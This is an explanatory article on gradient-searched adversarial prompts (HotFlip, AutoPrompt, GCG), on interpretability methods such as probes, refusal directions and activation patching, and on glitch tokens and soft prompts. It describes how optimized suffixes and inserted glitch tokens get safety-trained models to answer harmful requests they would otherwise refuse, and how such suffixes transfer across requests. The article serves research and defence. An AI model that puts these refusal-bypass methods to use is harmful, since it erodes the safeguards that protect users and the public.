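# What gradient-found adversarial prompts reveal about how language models represent instructions

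## How gradient search finds prompts, and how researchers look inside the model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Users have to put whatever they want from the finished model into the prompt, the text that it continues. People write most prompts in ordinary language, but a computer can also search for one by starting from an arbitrary string, swapping pieces in and out, and keeping the changes that make a chosen output more likely. The resulting strings steer the model even though they often look like noise, with word fragments, stray punctuation and several scripts run together. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023, made these strings famous by finding ones that got safety-trained chat models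 to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

These strings are a vulnerability for security engineers to fix, and they are also evidence for researchers who study how models work. A string that means nothing to a human reader can produce the same behaviour as an instruction, and something inside the model must account for that. Finding it takes some knowledge of the model's internals, which is easiest to learn from a harmless prompt.

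### An instruction on its way through the model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses harmless requests such as "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health." A chat model splits this sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector learned in training. After this step, the model works only with vectors.

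Chat software wraps the user's request in a template before passing it to the model. One marker before the request opens the user's turn, and markers after it close that turn and open the assistant's. These chat template tokens have their own embeddings, and they are the same whether the user asks about yoga or explosives.

Every token position now carries a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the embedding. Each layer of the network adds to it twice, once from an attention module and once from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the arithmetic of layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

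$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

In these equations, each attention module and MLP adds to the vector without overwriting what is already there. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus the sum of their outputs, which is why researchers can ask how much any one component contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values. At the position of "benefits", a head might give most of its weight to "three", which adds information about the number to the vector there. Many heads do this in parallel. The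 MLP handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider one, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back. Much of the model's recall of facts seems to happen in these blocks, so an MLP could be what links yoga to flexibility.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, such as "Sure", appends it to the text and runs again to pick the next one.

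The last position before the answer begins holds a template token, which has no content of its own. MLPs cannot move information between positions, so any information about yoga that affects the first word of the reply must have reached that position through attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) bases its analysis on this fact. It divides an attacked prompt into the instruction, the adversarial suffix and the template tokens before the answer, and examines what information flows from each part to the next.

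### Optimized prompts, soft prompts and glitch tokens

Researchers study several kinds of strange input, which differ in what reaches the model's first layer. An optimized prompt consists of real tokens with properly learned embeddings, in a sequence that nobody would write. An adversarial suffix is an optimized prompt that an attacker appends to a request to get past a refusal. The search that finds these suffixes also has harmless uses. For example, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) uses it to find unreadable substitutes for everyday prompts.

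Training a soft prompt means adjusting the model's input vectors directly, without going through the embedding table. The resulting vectors may not match any token's embedding. Users can't type a soft prompt into a chat window, so using one requires direct access to the model's input layer.

A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that makes the model behave erratically, usually because the token was rare or absent in training and the model never learned a useful embedding for it. A search may be needed to find such a token, but not to construct it.

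### Ranking token swaps with a gradient

Suppose the aim is a short prompt after which the model will write "The train leaves at noon." The search needs a measure of failure, and the usual choice is the negative log-probability of the target sentence:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the target. The loss $L$ falls as the sentence becomes more likely.

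Neural networks learn by following gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each number in a vector moved a tiny amount. A soft prompt can be optimized by repeatedly computing the gradient at its input vectors and taking a small step that lowers the loss. This doesn't work for tokens because the step ends between rows of the embedding table, and there is no token halfway between "train" and "noon". Looking up a row by its number also has no derivative.

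One can get around the second obstacle by writing each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's own number and 0 everywhere else. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain this in *ADAPT*, a paper on using prompt search to study internal features. Multiplying the vector by the embedding matrix gives the same row as a lookup, but unlike a lookup, multiplication has a derivative. A single backward pass then gives a derivative for every vocabulary entry at every position of the prompt.

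The first obstacle remains, and the search gets past it with an approximation. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token, $e'$ that of a candidate and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $e$, the predicted change in loss is

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e)^\top g$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, so raising the first coordinate increases the loss and raising the second decreases it. The current embedding is $(1, 0)$. A candidate at $(0, 1)$ would move the input by $(-1, 1)$, for a predicted change in loss of $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$. A candidate at $(2, 1)$ would move it by $(1, 1)$, for a predicted change of $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Both moves are the same length, but the candidate at $(0, 1)$ ranks first because its move is closer to the direction of steepest decrease in loss.

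A prompt of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about half a million single-token swaps, and testing them all would take half a million runs of the model. The gradient estimate takes one forward pass, one backward pass and many multiplications that need little compute. The same formula is useful beyond attacks. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token of an answer contributed to the score from a reward model, a network that grades answers during training.

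But the gradient is an accurate guide to the loss only near the current embedding, and a swap can move the embedding far from there. Suppose that in the example the true loss also contains a curved term, $\tfrac{1}{2}(u - v)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two coordinates of the move. At the starting point this term and its slope are both zero, so it doesn't affect the gradient. For the move $(-1, 1)$ it adds 2, so the top-ranked swap now raises the loss by 0.5. For the move $(1, 1)$ it adds nothing, so the second-ranked swap lowers the loss by 0.5 as predicted. The gradient therefore ranked the two swaps in the wrong order, and only running the model with each one in place would reveal the error. The estimate also assumes that everything else stays fixed, so two swaps that each help on their own may cancel out when made together.

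Cardoso and colleagues measured how accurate the gradient estimate is in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature, whereas GCG normally searches for prompts that produce a chosen piece of text. For 50 features, they went back over recorded searches, proposed new token swaps at each stage and checked which ones helped. Among the candidates that the gradient had shortlisted, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly from the best rank to the worst, though the largest gains clustered near the top. When the researchers drew candidates from the model's own predictions, many useful swaps had poor gradient ranks, and the tokens in the worst ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting. Repeated searches from the same starting prompt also reached different activations, with a median spread of 0.20 relative to the strongest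 activation known from a text dataset.

Some of this noise may come from the task, since it is hard to find the one word that a feature responds to, and a target sentence probably gives the search more guidance. Still, the result matters for interpreting optimized prompts, because the search settles on one of many strings that would have worked. A given token may be there because it has an effect, or only because the search never replaced it.

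### From HotFlip to GCG

The swap estimate for text goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that sorted news stories by topic and read text one character at a time. The attack used the gradient to find the character changes that would most increase the classifier's error, and recomputed the gradient after each change. Changing about 4% of the characters on average fooled the classifier at moderate confidence, and human readers hardly noticed. Swapping whole words was harder because each replacement had to keep the meaning of the sentence. Under that rule, the attack produced only 41 successful examples, 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had got right. Later methods dropped the rule, which gave them many more replacements to choose from but also made the resulting text look like gibberish.

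HotFlip made a new change for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short string that would work on any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, took the best candidates from the linear estimate and scored those by their actual loss. They tested this on models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting a common negative pronoun in front of the second sentence made a model label 99.43% of the pairs in the "follows" category as contradictions. The training data had a known bias that tied such words to contradiction, and the search had found that the model used this shortcut. Universal triggers are the best case for treating adversarial inputs as evidence about the model in general, because a trigger found for one sentence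 may only reveal something about that sentence.

The following year, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the method in *AutoPrompt* to measure what a model had already learned before anyone trained it for a particular task. They added trigger tokens found by the search to film reviews, had the model fill in a blank, and took its answer as a verdict on the film. Both RoBERTa and BERT, an older model, did better with searched prompts than with handwritten ones in sensible English. RoBERTa judged 85.2% of test reviews correctly with a handwritten prompt and 91.4% with the best searched prompt, a jumble of loosely film-related words. A version trained specifically on the task reached 96.7%. BERT went from 63.2% to 82.3%. Shin and colleagues treat such scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, since a model may fail only because the prompt was bad.

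GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same core procedure. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, each round uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, measures the actual loss for a random selection of them, and keeps the best. The biggest change was the target. Zou and colleagues attacked chat models with safety training, and they optimized the suffix to make an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here's how" as likely as possible, expecting the model to continue in the same way.

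A suffix's universality is the share of different requests on which it succeeds against the same model. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized on a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%, though these percentages depend partly on the classifier used to label successes. Wallace and colleagues had earlier used "universal" to describe the aim of their search, which optimized over many inputs at once. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead measured universality after the search, and it can arise even when the search didn't aim for it.

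An adversarial input transfers when it succeeds on a request or a model for which nobody optimized it. Universality is how widely a suffix made for one request transfers to others. Inputs can also transfer between models. In the sentence-pair test, Wallace and colleagues left one model out of the search, and their negative pronoun still cut that model's accuracy on the "follows" pairs from about 91% to 0.5%. The models had learned from the same biased data, so this result shows a shared behavior but does not by itself imply a shared internal mechanism.

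### Looking inside: correlation, necessity and sufficiency

Loss values and success rates measure a model's outputs. To find out how a string has its effect, researchers examine the vectors inside the model, and they can draw conclusions of three different strengths. If an internal signal grows whenever a prompt asks for a list, as the yoga request does, the signal is correlated with list requests. It is necessary for list-writing if removing it stops the model from producing lists. It is sufficient if inserting it while the model runs on some other prompt makes the model write a list that nobody requested. A signal can pass one of these last two tests and fail the other. For example, if two signals can each produce a list alone, the model still writes lists when either one is removed, so both are sufficient but neither is necessary.

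A **probe** is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the model's activations (the vectors that the input produces). High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property, so the information can be extracted from them, but it does not show that the model uses that information. Shin and colleagues add that a probe has learned parameters of its own, so part of its accuracy may come from the probe's training rather than from the model. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

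Melamed and colleagues used probes to distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy at many layers, even with only a few activation values. When they set those values to zero, this disrupted natural prompts about as much as optimized ones in most layers. The values therefore marked a difference between the two kinds of prompt, but optimized prompts did not especially rely on them. This would not matter for a detector, which only has to recognize optimized prompts.

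According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes many concepts as **linear directions** in activation space, so the activation vector is roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its current strength. To find a candidate direction, researchers often average the activations over inputs that have some property and subtract the average over inputs that lack it. Arditi and colleagues obtained the refusal direction this way from harmful and harmless requests.

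Once researchers have found a direction, they can remove it from the model's activations or add it to them. To remove it from an activation $x$, they compute $x' = x - (\hat r^\top x)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. This leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. For example, if $x = (3, 2)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, then $x' = (0, 2)$. If removing the direction changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction is necessary for it. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations of Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

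Neither test shows that the direction captures the whole concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a successful direction may be only one of several structures that affect the same behaviour. They also list concepts that models seem to encode in curved or other nonlinear ways, and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with exceptions.

**Sparse autoencoders** search for directions without anyone naming a concept beforehand. A model is thought to represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions, by packing them into overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It converts an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimizes

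$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes using many features at once. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and give it a label.

The labels are less reliable than they seem. Barez and colleagues report that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the features. A feature can also miss cases that its label covers. One that seems to detect words starting with S may not activate on "short", because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. Good reconstruction therefore shows that a set of features is one workable description of the activations, and other sets may work equally well. To test whether the model's behaviour depends on a feature, researchers again have to intervene,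 switching the feature off and on and checking that nothing unrelated changes.

In **activation patching**, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy selected activations from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes. This doesn't require them to start with a concept. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the effect as how closely the patched run recovers the output of the first run. If the copied activations reproduce the first run's behaviour, they were sufficient to do so in the context of the second prompt, but the rest of the second run is still in place and may be contributing. The result also depends on which layers, components and positions the researchers copy, and copying an entire module shows little about which part of it was responsible.

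**Attention knockout** tests whether a behaviour needs a particular flow of information. Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, the researcher sets the scores between two groups of positions to minus infinity. The weights there become zero, so no information passes directly from one group to the other. Ben-Tov and colleagues use this to cut the connection from a suffix to later parts of the text and count how many successful attacks then fail. If an attack fails, the connection was necessary, but if it still succeeds, the information may have passed through positions in between. Because attention weights always sum to one, blocking some positions also increases the weight on the others.

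Researchers often combine these interventions to isolate a set of components responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that such a set is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

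## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model never learned to read

A single glitch token is enough to make a model misbehave, whereas an optimized prompt works through many tokens together. In the clearest cases, researchers can trace the fault to one row of the embedding table. This makes glitch tokens the easiest of the strange inputs to explain, although the term now covers several different failures.

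### How a token ends up untrained

Developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), an algorithm that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbouring pairs in a sample of text. Each merge adds an entry to the vocabulary. After enough merges, common words have their own tokens, and so does any other string the sample repeats often enough. StarCoder2, an open family of code models, has several long tokens made of run-together placeholder Latin. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced them to a single document that repeated the string to illustrate long variable names in Java.

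The text sample used to build the tokenizer is usually smaller than the text the model later trains on, and it may come from different sources. If the model's training text leaves out the source of a token, the token stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears in training. BPE also keeps the shorter tokens it used to build longer ones. For example, " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary after BPE builds " TheNitromeFan" from it, although text containing the full name no longer produces the shorter token.

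Training adjusts an input embedding only when its token appears. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $x_t$ is the input vector at position $t$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = \sum_{t\,:\,\text{token at } t \,=\, i} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}$$

For a token that never occurs, the sum is empty and the embedding keeps its random starting values. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, an unused embedding is multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00001, less than 1% of the vector's original length remains after 500,000 steps. With or without weight decay, the vector that enters the first layer is unrelated to the token's string.

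On the output side, training does update the embeddings of unused tokens. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector $h$ and that token's output embedding $u_i$. The gradient for $u_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,h$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. An unused token is never the correct one, so each step moves its embedding away from $h$. The embeddings of all unused tokens therefore drift in a common direction, which keeps their probabilities close to zero. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embedding table for input and output, so the input embeddings of their unused tokens drift together too.

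Comparing models that share a tokenizer provides a test of this explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B built its tokenizer from the same dataset they trained the model on, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in the model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data. They also confirmed 67 in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, a separately developed model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. The models differ in other ways, but a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data would produce this pattern.

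### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across glitch tokens while developing a way to search for prompts that make GPT-2 produce a chosen word. They adjusted input embeddings by gradient while holding them close to the embeddings of real tokens. The method relies on related tokens lying near one another, so they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each. The same few out-of-place tokens kept appearing. Some were control characters, and others were strings such as " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", where the leading space is part of the token. Many were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

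When Rumbelow and Watkins prompted ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan", it output "182". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, produced statements that it could not hear, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, or insults. Its output for the same prompt also varied at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so rounding errors decided between them.

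They then ran the repetition test on every token in the vocabulary and found 374 problem cases. They called about 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023.

Readers of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* worked out in the comments that several of the names belong to users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The developers probably built the tokenizer on text where these usernames were frequent, then filtered out the comments before training the model. One reader noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated such usernames as numbers, which might explain the "182". If so, the token had received a little training, from text in which numbers surrounded it. Glitch tokens vary in how little training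 they received, and the same token can behave differently from model to model. In Land and Bartolo's later tests, " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model whose tokenizer introduced it.

### Detection from weights, clusters and activations

Asking a model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary can reveal glitch tokens, but this takes many hours. The detection methods from 2024 each narrowed the search using a signal that was faster to compute, then tested the candidates with prompts.

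Land and Bartolo worked from the model's weights. If a model has separate input and output tables, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, because weight decay leaves the unused ones near zero. If it has a single table, they take a set $R$ of entries known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and compute their average. They then measure how far each token's direction is from that average:

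$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} u_i, \qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

Tokens with a low $C_i$ are suspected glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make any normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. Because OLMo's training data are public, they could also compare the ranking with how often each token occurred in the data. The two correlated strongly, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. When they tested OLMo's whole vocabulary of nearly 50,000 tokens, 191 met the 1% criterion, and 175 of these were among the 993 tokens that the ranking had selected. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. OpenAI's models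 before GPT-4o also mishandled many of the candidates that Land and Bartolo took from open models with the same tokenizer.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used a wider definition. They asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed at any of these. This gave them 7,895 glitch tokens. In Llama 2 these tended to lie close together in embedding space, and the team's detector, GlitchHunter, uses this clustering. It links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours and splits the resulting network into dense groups. It then tests 5% of the tokens in each group, drops the groups where it finds no glitch tokens, and regroups the rest until the set stops shrinking. On eight open models it found 63% of the glitch tokens, and over 99% of the tokens it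 flagged were glitch tokens. The per-model timings average about 83 minutes a run, against 365 for testing every token.

Later the same year, *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared the attention weights and MLP activations of glitch tokens and normal tokens in Llama 2. The difference between the two groups grew through the model and was largest from layer 19 to layer 31, the last layer. The paper's detector tests a random 10% of the vocabulary, trains a classifier on the activations of those tokens, and applies it to the rest. It then retests every token the classifier flags, so its precision is 100%. It found 64% of the glitch tokens in five open models in an average of 89 minutes. GlitchHunter found only 27% in the same comparison, far below the score reported in its own paper.

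GlitchMiner, which Wu and colleagues presented at AAAI in January 2026, uses gradients to find glitch tokens. It treats the search as an optimization over discrete tokens, the same kind of problem GCG solves to find a suffix.

These detectors don't all test for the same thing. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 entries, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens. For the chat version of that model, Li and colleagues' results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens, while Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425. Part of the gap between the last two figures comes from the prompts, because Li and colleagues showed the model worked examples first, whereas Zhang and colleagues just asked it to repeat the token and required an exact match.

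The model must have seen most of the tokens on the longer lists during training. Li and colleagues' examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled. In the three chat datasets they checked, glitch tokens made up more than 2% of all tokens on average, far too many for strings that hardly occur in ordinary text. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 also shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, although text missing from their common training data should have affected both, since they use the same tokenizer. The broad definition therefore includes both tokens that a model never learned to read and tokens that it learned to use but can't spell or measure. The explanation from the embedding table applies only to the first kind.

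### Repair by splitting the token

A string can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. If the single token for a string is faulty, the model may still handle shorter tokens that spell out the same bytes well. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to repair glitch tokens without changing the model's weights. For example, a model given "fortawesome", a single glitch token, described a game about building forts. When a space split the string into "fort awesome", the model correctly described an icon library.

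Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token forces such a split, but it can also break normal tokens, because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, "rastructure" is a glitch token but also a step in building "Infrastructure", which is normal. Without the rule, "Infrastructure" splits into three pieces and fails too. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting these rules fixed 37% of glitch tokens but broke nearly 10% of normal ones, so the share of faulty tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

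GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens after tokenization, without changing the tokenizer. For each glitch token, it lists the sequences of normal tokens that produce exactly the same bytes, ranks them with a quick estimate, and tests up to eight on repetition, spelling and length. The best candidate must pass a further set of prompts before it enters a table of replacements. When the model is in use, GlitchPatch checks each incoming token against the table and replaces any that are listed. Inputs without a listed token reach the model unchanged, so performance on them can't get worse.

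Tang and colleagues tried this on ten open models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7-Flash and older ones such as Llama 3.1. Under the wide three-task definition, 12% to 20% of each model's tokens were glitch tokens. GlitchPatch repaired 85% of them on average, from 80.5% in the small Gemma 4 E4B to 91% in Llama 3.1 70B. This cut the average share of glitch tokens from 14.9% to 2.3%.

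| Repair method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired, mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | MLP activations while the model runs | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings of the glitch tokens | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained module | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens that enter the model | 85.1% |

GlitchPatch fixed 82% of the tokens that the models could not even repeat, which suggests that its gains don't come only from short tokens being easier to spell and count. Splitting everything into single characters or bytes did much worse, repairing about half of the glitch tokens in the three models where the team tried it, so the choice of pieces matters. GlitchPatch also raised average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens from 45% to 68% across questions about named things, exact copying and code completion.

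In Qwen3.8-27B, 3,681 of 29,451 glitch tokens remained. Of these, 1,473, mostly short fragments and single bytes, had no usable alternative in the vocabulary. Most of the others had alternatives, but none of those alternatives performed enough better than the original to qualify. The study covers only models with public weights. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 but did not test either model.

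### A failure of lookup, with one exception

In many of the 2023 examples, the model performed the requested task, but on the wrong string. When asked to repeat one token, GPT-3 answered "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'". A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post asked ChatGPT what a certain Japanese glitch token was, and ChatGPT replied that it needed more information. When he told it to repeat his question, it wrote "What is?", so it had read the rest of the question but got nothing from the token.

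Tang and colleagues tested something close to this by putting glitch tokens into ordinary sentences and asking about the normal words nearby. Three models averaged 89.4% correct before the repair and 89.3% after it. If the glitch tokens had been garbling the text around them, the repair should have raised the score. The repair's success in restoring so many tokens elsewhere supports the same conclusion, since it changes only the tokens and leaves the text and the weights the same. The model could already follow the instruction, and in most cases it could read the string once it was split into familiar pieces.

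GlitchProber's own repair is harder to fit into this account. It strengthens MLP neurons that are active for nearly all normal tokens and weakens those that are inactive for all of them, using the same adjustment for every glitch token. Zhang and colleagues report that this fixed half of the cases in their five models. A uniform adjustment adds no information about which string a token represents, so in those cases the embedding must still have identified the token. Something was going wrong later in the network, so a blank row in the embedding table can't be the whole explanation.

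The lookup account does not explain why glitch tokens weaken refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted random glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them, and to 6.1% after GlitchPatch had replaced the tokens it could. The requests were otherwise the same, so the tokens must have weakened the refusals. The team gives no rate for the same requests without any inserted string, so some of the remaining 6.1% may be failures that would have happened anyway. Land and Bartolo mention one possible reason for the weaker refusals, that such tokens push a model outside the conditions it was trained for. On that view, safety training is less robust to odd inputs than the ability to follow a request, but Tang and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to check.

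Apart from this result, glitch tokens reveal little about how a model represents instructions. Optimized prompts also tend to contain rare tokens, but glitch tokens make the output erratic, whereas an attacker needs one particular output.

### Patching tokens or removing the cause

GlitchPatch's table is specific to one tokenizer and one version of a model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any further training. Rebuilding took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight A100 graphics processors for the models in the study. The table can only cover tokens that a detector has already found. GlitchPatch may still be the sensible choice for a model that is already in use, because changing the vocabulary would mean retraining at least part of the network.

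Developers can remove most of the cause of truly untrained tokens before training the model. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data and processing both in the same way. They also suggest converting every vocabulary entry to text and back, which exposes entries that no text can produce. In Cohere's Command R models, this check found more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the model could never receive as input. A small training run before the full one would reveal other unused tokens. Limiting how much a single document can contribute to a merge might have kept the placeholder Latin out of StarCoder2's vocabulary.

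The 10 confirmed tokens in GPT-NeoX suggest how much matching the tokenizer's training data to the model's can reduce glitch tokens, though BPE will always leave some fragments in the vocabulary. Matching would help much less with tokens that are glitches only under the wide definition. On average, 22% of the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found failed only at counting characters, and a model can see a word millions of times as a single token without learning how many letters it has.

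## Soft prompts: instructions written as vectors instead of words

An untrained glitch token has an embedding that the model never learned to use. In a soft prompt, by contrast, training has adjusted every vector to have a precise effect, but none of the vectors belongs to a token. A soft prompt can steer a model better than a written instruction can, but people can't read it.

### Training the input while the model stays fixed

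Prompt tuning needs a model, whose weights stay frozen, and a set of examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The developer puts a few extra vectors in front of each review's embeddings. Gradient steps then adjust only the extra vectors. If $P$ stands for these vectors and $E(x)$ for the embeddings of a review $x$ with label $y$, training looks for

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p(y \mid P, E(x))\right]$$

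The same $P$ has to work for every review. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, a prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 adjustable numbers, while the model has eight billion weights.

Prefix tuning also adds extra positions, but it trains the vectors at those positions in every layer. Prompt tuning trains only the input vectors, and the network computes the deeper ones from them. Li and Liang introduced prefix tuning in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which reports that performance dropped significantly when they trained only the input layer. Longer prefixes improved performance up to 200 positions for summarization and 10 for turning tables into text. A soft prompt can copy any written prompt exactly by using its embeddings, and a prefix can copy any soft prompt, but some prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt and some soft prompts have no equivalent written prompt.

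The training loss doesn't reward a vector for matching a token's embedding, so gradient steps almost always end somewhere else. *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a researcher's write-up, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B in which four vectors were trained to have the same effect as the instruction "Be concise." The nearest vocabulary entries were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

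### Why the nearest words can mislead

Looking up the nearest token is still the obvious way to read a soft prompt. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the resulting text has to say anything about the task. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and added a second term to the loss:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E(d)\rVert^2}{L}$$

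Here $\ell$ is the ordinary task loss, $d$ is a text the researchers chose in advance, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards that text. They used 62 target texts that were irrelevant to the tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from a large text collection. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without this pull.

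| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer sought | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one of these prompts, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though the prompt's nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt, which the model used to grade film reviews, read as a line of computer code. Khashabi and colleagues also wrote accurate descriptions of the five tasks and pulled prompts towards those. This lowered accuracy by 1.6% on average, about as much as pulling prompts towards the irrelevant texts did.

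The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models and with longer prompts. Pulling the vectors toward the chosen text lowered accuracy on two-class film reviews by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With four vectors, the overlap with the chosen text stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete and accuracy hardly fell.

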